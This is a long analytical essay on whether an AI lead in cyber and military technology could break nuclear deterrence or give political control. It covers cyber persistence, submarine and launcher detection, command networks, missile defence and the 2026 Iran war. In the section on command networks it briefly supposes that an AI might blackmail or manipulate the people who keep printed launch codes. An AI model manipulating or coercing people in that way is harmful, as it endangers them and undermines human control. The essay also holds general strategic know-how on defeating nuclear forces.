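Persistence, or keeping access to a network after breaking in, could extend the advantage from a short lead. A patch closes the way in but does not necessarily remove an intruder who has already used it. The leader could spend its six months entering a rival's networks and still be there after the rival's models had caught up. But the rival could then use those models to hunt for intruders, and replacing servers or changing passwords would remove some of the leader's access. The longer the leader waited to attack, the less certain it could be of how much access it still had.

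Cyber attacks are difficult to time because they have to fit a military plan. Russia managed this in February 2022, when it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces relied on, about an hour before its troops invaded. But the Ukrainians found other means of communication and kept fighting.

To cause physical damage, an attacker needs to know how a particular plant works as well as control its computers, and many plants have mechanical safety devices that work independently of software. The Cooling Tower result suggests that AI is getting better at this kind of attack, since CyberScoop reported that the first version of Mythos Preview had failed that range before reaching the industrial equipment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

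The victim's repair time then determines how much stays broken. If an attacker keeps up a steady rate,

systems out of action = systems disabled per day × days needed to repair each one

An attacker who disables 40 electricity substations a day keeps about 10 out of service at a time if each repair takes six hours, and 560 if it takes two weeks. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and the operators restored it within about six hours, largely by sending staff to work the switches by hand. Recovery takes far longer if the attack wrecks equipment, because a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. The attacker also finds it hard to keep up the rate, since each attack gives the victim a chance to find the flaw and fix it everywhere else.

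### What half a year's lead could do

Against a prepared great power, a six-month cyber lead would probably be most useful for spying. The leader could read much of what the rival's companies and less careful ministries wrote, and might learn where its forces were and what its government intended. It could also slow the rival's AI projects by sabotage. If war came, it could badly disrupt the rival's ports, railways, fuel deliveries and military logistics in the first days, which might settle a short fight over a limited objective such as an island. A small state with poor defences and no powerful ally might be close to helpless against the same attacks.

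A great power can prepare for much of this. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges the United States to patch the most important flaws that the newest models reveal and then deploy AI that watches for attacks continuously, ideally within months. A government could also isolate more of its command networks, stock spare equipment and make its forces practise working without computers. Leaving aside attacks on nuclear command systems, which are more dangerous, an attacker who wants to disable a country's means of resistance has to succeed almost everywhere at once. An attacker with an 86 percent chance of defeating each of 20 independent systems would defeat all 20 only about one time in 20. Shared software would improve those odds because one flaw could open many systems, so a government has reason to run its most important systems on different software.

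Because offence is easier than defence, a follower with six-month-old models could still retaliate and do serious harm to hospitals, banks and utilities in the leading country. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

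Threats are also harder to make with hidden access than with missiles. A missile test impresses a rival without making the missile less useful. If a leader proves it can turn off a rival's power grid, the rival learns what to look for, but without proof the rival may not believe the threat. Secret access is therefore more useful at the start of a war than for extracting concessions in peacetime, unless the leader is willing to use it up on a demonstration.

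## Whether AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent

A country that used AI to shut down a rival's ports and power grid would still face its nuclear missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s that earlier conquerors had to defeat an army before they could threaten the people behind it, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even by the United States, although it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population.

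This security depends on second-strike capability, so the number of warheads a state owns matters less than the number an attacker cannot reach. The United States spreads its warheads among silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could defeat such forces by destroying every weapon in a "splendid first strike", disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or intercepting the missiles in flight.

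In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they think whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. They conclude that the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence remains intact. If AGI breaks deterrence, they expect grave danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take extreme risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

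### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly listen for sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it, while growing commercial shipping adds noise. Submarines have become so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

The search area is also enormous. If an underwater drone could hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, it would cover about 80 square kilometres, so watching 50 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 600,000 drones. Today's drones can't operate for long and struggle to communicate secretly over long distances. Some would have to operate in waters the rival patrols, where it could sabotage them.

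AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Besides sonar, a searcher could use magnetic detectors to pick up the slight disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar to pick up the faint surface wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale expects a large constellation of radar satellites to search for wakes in any weather. Satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only under clear skies. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

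A navy that detects a submarine leaving port or passing through a narrow stretch of sea only has to keep up with it, so its drones don't need to cover the whole ocean. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of sensors placed in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

During the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. The scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green think the Soviet Union was slow to adapt between the 1960s and the 1980s, which gave the United States an advantage. A great power can therefore leave part of its deterrent exposed for years. But even in that period, the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear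 forces at once.

The owner of the submarines can respond in many ways, such as jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or sending out drones that imitate one. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where their own navies can protect them. Fearon passes on the researcher Andrew Lim's suggestion that worried governments could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

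Tom Stefanick worked through many of these moves and countermoves and concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Winter-Levy finds this persuasive for the sensors that experts can foresee. He accepts that AI might invent a method nobody has thought of, and no study of known methods can rule that out.

### Mobile launchers and silos

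AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Intelligence agencies already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where pictures of them can be taken and used to train a model.

Faster analysis helps a great deal because a launcher keeps moving after somebody spots it. If it travels at speed v for a time t, it could be anywhere within a circle of area

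π(vt)²

A mobile launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres ten minutes after it is last seen, and 2,800 after half an hour. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller. An AI that cut the delay between sighting and strike from thirty minutes to ten would shrink the area to one-ninth. Driving faster is a cheap and effective countermeasure because doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area.

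Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has listed other countermeasures. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoy vehicles or, in a crisis, attack surveillance satellites. It can also hide launchers in tunnels and move them at night or under cloud. Most of these measures need no advanced AI, so a state that is behind in AI could protect its launchers without catching up.

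Silos cannot be concealed, and their concrete protects them less than it used to. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that hardening and concealment, the traditional ways to protect nuclear weapons, were both failing as missiles became more accurate and sensors improved. This is the best-supported part of the case against the sceptics, because it rests on improvements that came before advanced AI. Pimpale adds that a very accurate missile can destroy a silo with a small warhead and little fallout. He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo against it. His estimate covers only deaths from the strike itself, so the total would stay that low only if no weapons survived to retaliate.

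A state that doubts its silos would survive an attack can launch their missiles as soon as its sensors report one, before the enemy warheads land. Missiles between the United States and Russia or China take just under 30 minutes to arrive, but Pimpale notes that a submarine close to its target could cut this to about ten. Launching on warning makes accidents more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

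### Getting every weapon at once

An attacker has to find all these weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose a rival has 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the leader's sensors find each submarine with a probability of 95 percent and each launcher with a probability of 99 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding them all is

0.95¹² × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.54 × 0.37 ≈ 0.20

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 112 | Average number missed |
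|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| 95% | 99% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

In the 20 percent case, the sensors miss an average of one launcher and 0.6 submarines. Missing a submarine matters far more, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads, and there is a 46 percent chance that at least one goes undetected. The leader must also destroy everything it finds, with weapons that all work on time, so its chance of eliminating the rival's arsenal would be lower.

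The independence assumption favours the sceptics. If one model analyses all the data, its errors will probably have shared causes, so the leader will tend either to find every weapon or to miss many at once. In the extreme case, the leader finds all 12 submarines 95 percent of the time and none of them the other 5 percent. If it misses launchers only when it also misses the submarines, its chance of complete success rises from 20 to 95 percent. The average number of weapons missed is still 1.6, but a failure now leaves the rival's whole submarine fleet intact.

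Correlated errors also make the odds harder to know. If the leader's sensors have an independent 99.9 percent chance of finding each of the 112 weapons, they have an 89 percent chance of finding them all. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the rival has a secret way to hide some of them, the overall chance falls to 80 percent, and even perfect sensors could not raise it above 90. Only good intelligence about the rival's method would help, because the leader can test its sensors on its own submarines but not against a deception it has never seen.

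Decoys create a similar difficulty. If the rival adds 900 decoys to its 100 launchers, a system that judges 95 percent of vehicles correctly will identify 95 launchers, miss five, and mistake 45 decoys for launchers. The leader can catch more of the last five by treating doubtful vehicles as real, but it will then waste more warheads on decoys. It would have to attack all 1,000 vehicles to be certain of targeting every launcher.

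Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. The hard step is sensor fusion, which means deciding which faint detections come from the same object. If two sensors each make 20 detections, there are more than two quintillion ways to pair them. Computers can quickly find the best pairing for two sensors, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best match for three or more. Geist thinks even quantum computers might not overcome this, and a rival can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

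The usual reply to arguments from complexity, that AI needs only a good approximation, is weaker here than in ordinary war planning, because a country that is merely better than its rival at finding submarines can still lose its cities. But Geist's argument has a gap. Results about intractability usually concern the hardest cases, and better sensors might produce data so clear that little data fusion is needed. Winter-Levy doubts that he would go as far as Geist.

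Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a second argument from Geist, that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" because it improves deception as well as detection. An AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed or make drones sound like submarines. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to speed up this contest between hiding and finding, with advantages that are short-lived and hard to judge at the time. A government that cannot judge its own advantage has less reason to risk nuclear retaliation by relying on it.

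### Disabling the command network

The country leading in AI could try to block the order to fire instead of attacking the weapons. Nuclear command systems detect attacks, help leaders decide how to respond, and carry their orders to the forces. The American command system contains more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by the Modern War Institute's.

Winter-Levy thinks hacking nuclear command systems is the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the most uncertain. Results from 2026 strengthen this concern, since AI models broke into a hardened test network every time. But no staff were monitoring that network, and nuclear command systems are probably among the best-defended networks anywhere. The warheads are harder to reach. Goldstein and Salib point out that they are not connected to any network and can work with 1950s technology, so a hacker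 would have to attack the systems that transmit the launch order.

Fearon proposes air gapping those systems much more rigorously. Some orders must still travel by radio, especially to submarines and mobile launchers. He suggests protecting these with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. An AI cannot steal a printed table over a network, but it might blackmail or manipulate the people who keep the tables. Fearon admits he does not know what could be done if AI became that good at controlling people.

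Governments also build redundancy into nuclear command systems. They run separate networks on different frequencies and with different software, keep command posts in aircraft, and dig some bunkers 700 metres underground. The leader would have to disable every channel, because the rival could order a strike through any that still worked.

The leader could not rehearse the attack on the rival's real network, because testing malware there might look like the start of a nuclear war. It would have to build a model of a system whose details the rival keeps secret.

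Even a successful attack on a rival's nuclear communications would have only a temporary effect, because the weapons would still exist and engineers would start restoring communications at once. Fearon argues that the leader would therefore have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. Winter-Levy thinks hacking could give the leader time to do that, since a delay of several hours might let it hunt down launchers or destroy missiles in their silos before anyone ordered a launch. The two sides are fairly close on this point, as Pimpale also considers outright hacking of warning systems unlikely but thinks AI could confuse or delay them.

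Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for commanders to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass the authority to launch to lower commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Russia reportedly still maintains it. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

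Goldstein and Salib expect governments to do more to protect their nuclear deterrents if they come to fear AGI. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch, so an assassination could temporarily prevent one. The United States could let more people give the order, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling it. These measures would protect deterrence against an attack on the country's leadership, but Goldstein and Salib call them extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

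### Intercepting the missiles

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that a missile defence gives decisive protection only if it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion, but the report found that no system had proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. It judged that American defences would probably remain weak for the next 15 years even against one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, and that Russian and Chinese missiles would be much harder to stop.

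Each phase of a missile's flight is hard to defend against for a different reason. For the first three to five minutes, its bright engines make it easy to see, but an interceptor has to be close enough to reach it in that time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and light decoys coast beside it because there is no air to slow them down. The last phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, takes less than a minute.

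President Trump's Golden Dome programme, which he ordered in January 2025, would put interceptors in orbit to catch missiles in the first phase of flight. The US Air Force started work on this idea in 1961, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the new plan as more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme from about 35 years ago. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system meeting the president's stated goals would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space interceptors accounting for 60 percent of the total.

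TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasons for this cost. The system would keep 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage ten missiles at a time. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are within reach of any launch site at once. CBO allows two shots at each missile, so 20 interceptors have to be in range, which takes thousands in orbit. Air resistance also brings each one down after about five years, so the United States would need about 30,000 over 20 years, at an average of $22 million each.

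The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. In CBO's system, the space layer costs $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. If a rival could add a missile for $200 million, the defender would have to spend 370 times as much to counter it. This ratio somewhat overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the same satellites could also engage missiles launched later or from a distant site. A rival would prevent that reuse by launching many missiles together from one region. CBO concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have.

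Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects CBO's figure and says the programme will stay within $185 billion. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the programme first briefed CBO only five days before a Senate hearing in September, so CBO had priced its own design instead of the Pentagon's. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, says the estimate depends on assumptions about the number and type of interceptors (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also says that no air defence can protect the whole country all the time. Guetlein conceded in April that interceptors in space might prove too expensive (Defense One, *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome*, 2026). A cheaper Golden Dome is possible, but it would probably leave out much of what makes the idea threatening to Russia and China.

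A rival could also build weapons that evade missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop, apparently in part because of American missile defence. The American Physical Society also lists cruise missiles and warheads that manoeuvre in flight. Fearon argues that a near-perfect shield would push states towards other means of delivery, and that a government could not reliably estimate its chance of stopping all of them. AI could help a defender find such weapons, but the defender would again need almost complete success.

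### If military research became ten times cheaper

Pimpale makes the most detailed case that AI could overcome these obstacles. He accepts that a first strike has been out of reach, but blames cost more than physics. An attacker would need radar satellites, underwater drones, accurate missiles and tens of thousands of interceptors, all at the same time, and no country could afford them. He expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only the leader has this AI, its rival's costs won't fall.

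He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent, and both are mostly cognitive work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching their products, which mixes office work with physical labour and materials. Pimpale thinks many components are expensive for the same reasons. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

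These figures support a large saving, but probably not a tenfold one. If AI eliminated the companies' research and administration costs and halved all their other costs, the total would fall four- to sixfold. A tenfold fall would require AI to cut manufacturing and launch costs by 68 to 80 percent rather than by half. That might happen if suppliers' prices collapsed too, but Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on better robots, and without them the cost of physical work would limit the savings. The savings would also be smaller for mass-produced equipment, because a programme that builds 30,000 interceptors already spreads its design costs over many units.

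Pimpale illustrates the cost-exchange ratio with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. In his example, AI reverses the ratio by cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. This would be a serious change, because a much richer country could then outspend its rival, but it would not make defence cheap. If the rival then used AI to halve the cost of its own missiles, each interceptor would cost twice as much as a missile.

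His argument is stronger when he combines the parts, because missile defence need not stop a full attack if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's weapons. The relevant cost is then that of stopping the few missiles that remain, rather than that of countering each new missile the rival builds. CBO's system could engage ten missiles at once. At a tenth of the price, it would cost about $120 billion over 20 years, which is less than Guetlein's budget for Golden Dome, and a great power could buy several.

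Cheap interceptors could make up for missed launchers, but they would do much less about a missed submarine. If one launcher with a single-warhead missile escapes, four interceptors that each have an independent 50 percent chance of hitting would stop the warhead 94 percent of the time. If a submarine escapes and releases 100 warheads, firing four interceptors at each would take 400 interceptors and let about six warheads through. A 91 percent chance of stopping all 100 would take 1,000 interceptors. Hitting the submarine's missiles before they release their warheads would be far more efficient, but Russian and Chinese missile submarines carry at least 12 missiles each, which is more than CBO's system could engage at once.

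Pimpale's argument also requires the leader's advantage to last while it builds all this. The rival would see thousands of satellites going into orbit, and could add to its arsenal or get similar AI in the meantime. Pimpale answers that adding weapons works only for a while if each one costs the rival more than it costs the leader to defeat it. Winter-Levy doubts that AI will break deterrence, but suggests that a rival might not notice if AI only made the leader much better at analysing data it already collects. That could expose mobile launchers, but would probably do less against submarines, since AI cannot analyse signals that no sensor has picked up.

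### How certain a government would have to be

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both expect AI to make launchers and submarines easier to find. They disagree about whether the rival's countermeasures would cost less than the leader's sensors, how far AI would cut the cost of weapons, and how long only one country would benefit. Better evidence about submarine detection would do most to settle the dispute, but navies keep most of it secret.

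There is also a disagreement that engineering cannot settle, about how much certainty a government would want. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons achieves nothing useful, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. The "damage limitation" school, whose view has long been American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage also makes threats more believable. Someone from the first school could accept all of Pimpale's forecasts and still think the leading country had gained little, as long as a few of its rival's submarines survived.

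A simple calculation gives an idea of what each school is assuming. Let a successful strike cost the attacker nothing and a failed one cost 100, and let w be the expected cost of waiting. With a chance of success p, attacking looks better than waiting when

(1 − p) × 100 < w, or p > 1 − w/100

In peacetime w might be 1, and the government would need to be 99 percent sure of destroying every weapon before it struck. In a crisis, a government that saw a 40 percent chance of a full nuclear attack on itself would put w at 40 and might strike with 60 percent confidence. If destroying some weapons and intercepting others with missile defence reduced the harm from an incomplete strike from 100 to 30, the same government would prefer to attack even if it were sure that some weapons would survive.

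The formula leaves out much of what restrains governments. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Its leaders doubted the public would accept such an attack and did not want to start another war. Lalwani asks what a president would do today if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust a claim nobody could test enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

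Horowitz's work suggests that such caution might not last. He argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much during the early hype and too little later, when it works better than they believe. A government could overestimate its chances during the early hype, and it could not correct the mistake through practice.

Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. A rival that knew its weapons were vulnerable would have a reason to use them early, and the leader, knowing this, would have more reason to attack. An AI that could find most but not all of the rival's weapons might therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving the leader an advantage it could safely use.

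## Why military superiority may not bring political control

A country that leads in AGI could have far better conventional forces than its rival and still be unable to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and argues that nuclear weapons turned it into an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to bid more gets its way. A government whose army is losing can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its military strength.

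### How much risk each side will accept

A small model shows what AI would have to change. Let v be what a government gains by prevailing instead of backing down, and c what a nuclear war would cost it. The government will accept a chance p of nuclear war as long as (1 − p)v is greater than pc, so its highest bid is

p = v / (v + c)

Suppose either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, keeping power is worth 50 to Kim Jong Un, and removing him is worth 2 to Washington. Each side will then accept a risk of war up to v/(v + c), where v is the value of prevailing and c is the loss from war. That limit is 33 percent for Kim and about 2 percent for Washington. It does not depend directly on economic output or the quality of either side's tanks. AI could raise Washington's limit by reducing its expected losses, through missile defence or an attack that destroyed most of Kim's weapons, but those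 losses would have to fall from 100 to 4 just to match Kim's limit.

The numbers are invented, and real governments can only guess at each other's limits. The model also favours the sceptics by assuming that the leader cares less than its rival, which is reasonable for North Korea. But if the leader believed that a rival's AI project threatened its survival, it might value stopping the project as much as the rival valued keeping it. Both would then bid high, and a nuclear war would become more likely without either side gaining control.

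Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still have little ability to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet American leverage over Russia has clear limits. North Korea is an imperfect test because nuclear weapons made it safer but were not its only protection. Its government lasted for more than fifty years after the Korean War before its first nuclear test in 2006, with China as its ally and Seoul within range of its artillery.

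### What nuclear weapons leave exposed

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others must rely on conventional forces or a protector, and Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies better at taking their territory. He cites the precedent of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Russia, Armenia's treaty ally, did not stop it.

A state that protects an ally has to risk nuclear war on the ally's behalf, and it usually cares less about the ally than about its own cities. Fearon applies the same reasoning to marginal territory that a nuclear power would like to keep but would not risk destruction for. His example is China using AI-improved targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The leader in AI could win such a war without disabling anyone's nuclear deterrent if the United States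 decided that Taiwan was not worth a nuclear exchange.

Pressure over trade and technology carries even less nuclear risk, since a government is unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a rival's refusal to sell it chips or AI services. Such pressure could seriously harm the economy of a country that is behind in AI over time, though Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed.

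If superior force is enough to control states without nuclear weapons, a leader could come close to dominance without disarming any great power. The nine nuclear states produce a little over half of world output. If the United States or China drew every non-nuclear country into its bloc, the bloc would produce roughly 60 to 70 percent of world output, well above the half that Davidson thinks a bloc needs to outgrow everyone else.

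### The American nuclear monopoly

During the US nuclear monopoly, from August 1945 to August 1949, no rival could answer American nuclear threats with its own, but the advantage was limited. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the American stockpile contained two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and assembling one took 39 people more than two days. Only about 30 bombers, all in a single group, could carry them.

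American officials nevertheless hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, teased Secretary of State James Byrnes about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting ended without agreement.

| Years | What Washington wanted from Moscow | What happened |
|---|---|---|
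| 1945 | More representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria | Moscow allowed a few token ministers |
| 1946 | Soviet troops out of northern Iran | They left in May, after pressure at the United Nations and an Iranian promise of oil rights |
| 1946 | International control of atomic energy, with inspections | Moscow refused |
| 1948 | No communist takeover in Czechoslovakia | The communists took power in February |
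| 1948–49 | An end to the blockade of West Berlin | Moscow lifted it after eleven months, when an airlift had kept the city supplied |

During the Berlin crisis of 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin did not order his forces to shoot down the planes supplying Berlin. The American atomic monopoly may have helped to restrain him, and may have kept his army out of Western Europe, but we cannot know whether he would have invaded without it. The monopoly did not give Washington control of events in Eastern Europe.

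Advocates of a decisive advantage can fairly say that the American atomic monopoly was a weak version of what they have in mind. In May 1949 an American military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. A country that led in AGI and had cheap, plentiful weapons that could stop an army would have much more leverage. Its government might also fear public opinion less than the American government did, or fear its rival more, and so be more willing to use its advantage.

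### Whether nuclear threats work

The United States had thousands of warheads by the late 1950s, so evidence from later decades is less open to the objection about numbers. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats, made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another give something up or face military force. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about 20 percent of the time, and other states about 32 percent. Nuclear-armed states did no better in territorial disputes either. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it already has but add little to its power to make others change course. The weapons are poorly suited to seizing land, and using them for a small gain would harm the user so much that the target doubts the threat.

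Counting threats leaves out governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. It may also make strong states look weak, since they need explicit threats mainly against their most stubborn opponents. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), counted crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. This is the more worrying result for sceptics, because it implies that superiority helps even when the other side can retaliate. The threat data and Kroenig's crisis data both contain few nuclear cases, so the results are sensitive to which episodes a researcher includes.

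Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation applies less well to AI because it covers weapons that governments are ashamed to use and that cannot hold ground. Drones that can take a town, or malware that can stop a port, have neither drawback, so threats to use them would be easier to believe. An older argument of Sechser's applies better. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) proposes that weak states often resist strong ones because they expect a concession to bring further demands, and that this fear grows with the challenger's strength. A leading state whose AI improved every month would be an extreme case. Under Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain, rivals would have to trust a promise of non-interference that the leading state would soon be strong enough to break.

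### Why occupations fail

Winter-Levy also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and against the Taliban, despite an overwhelming technological lead. Weisiger thinks AGI could even make occupations harder. He doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade people to act against their core interests. Once a population knows that the occupier has an AGI, he expects people to dismiss anything that suits the occupier, even if it is true, as machine propaganda. He also expects nationalist resistance to harden.

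A shortage of troops was part of the problem in Afghanistan and Iraq. James Quinlivan, a RAND mathematician, suggested in 1995 that securing a troubled population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At their peaks, foreign forces numbered about six per 1,000 in Iraq and five in Afghanistan. Local forces filled some of the gap, but in Afghanistan they collapsed in 2021 as the Americans left. More soldiers might have helped, though they would not have created an Afghan government that enough Afghans were willing to fight for.

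Other occupiers have succeeded. The Soviet Union controlled much of Eastern Europe for four decades, and sent in tanks when Hungary rebelled in 1956 and Czechoslovakia liberalised in 1968. Local communist parties governed for it, and neighbouring governments did not arm a resistance. It lacked both advantages when it tried to prop up a communist government in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and it withdrew after nine years. A government with AGI and few scruples would be more like the Soviet Union in Hungary than the United States in Iraq, so considering only the American failures would exaggerate how hard control would be.

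### The war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran is the first large test of AI-supported targeting against a whole state. It opened on 28 February 2026, with Maven helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes four official aims: destroying Iran's missiles and missile industry, destroying its navy, ending the threat from its allied armed groups, and guaranteeing that it could never obtain a nuclear weapon. President Trump also spoke of "freedom for the people" of Iran, according to defence-industry.eu's *Operation Epic Fury*. Kyiv Post's *Trump Lays Out ‘Clear’ Aims for Iran Strikes* noted at the time that he had not said what success in Tehran would look like once the bombing stopped.

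The campaign went very well militarily for the attackers. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) reports that the strikes killed dozens of Iranian leaders on the first day, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the ceasefire of 8 April they had eliminated Iran's small air force, its air defences and nearly all of its navy apart from speedboats. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that American forces achieved their objectives in 38 days. The three objectives he lists concern Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and its defence industry. He leaves out the two aims concerning Iran's allied groups and its nuclear programme, which depended most on what Iranians decided to do afterwards.

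The attackers gained much less politically. Bringing down Iran's government had been one of their main goals, but Khamenei's son succeeded him, and Al-Shalchi found that the government had kept power and taken a harder line. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the world's oil trade, and Raufoglu, in *6 Months Into The Iran War*, describes the strait as leverage that Iran kept despite its military losses. The United States and Iran signed an initial deal in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The ceasefire broke down in July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

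In late August Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reported that the nuclear programme was unresolved and that the war was draining American military stocks. Daily Sabah published an article titled *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026). Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) reported that the talks had frozen by mid-November, with both sides betting that time favoured them. On 3 December CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that an American naval blockade had redirected 163 commercial vessels, and that Iran was claiming another tanker had hit a mine.

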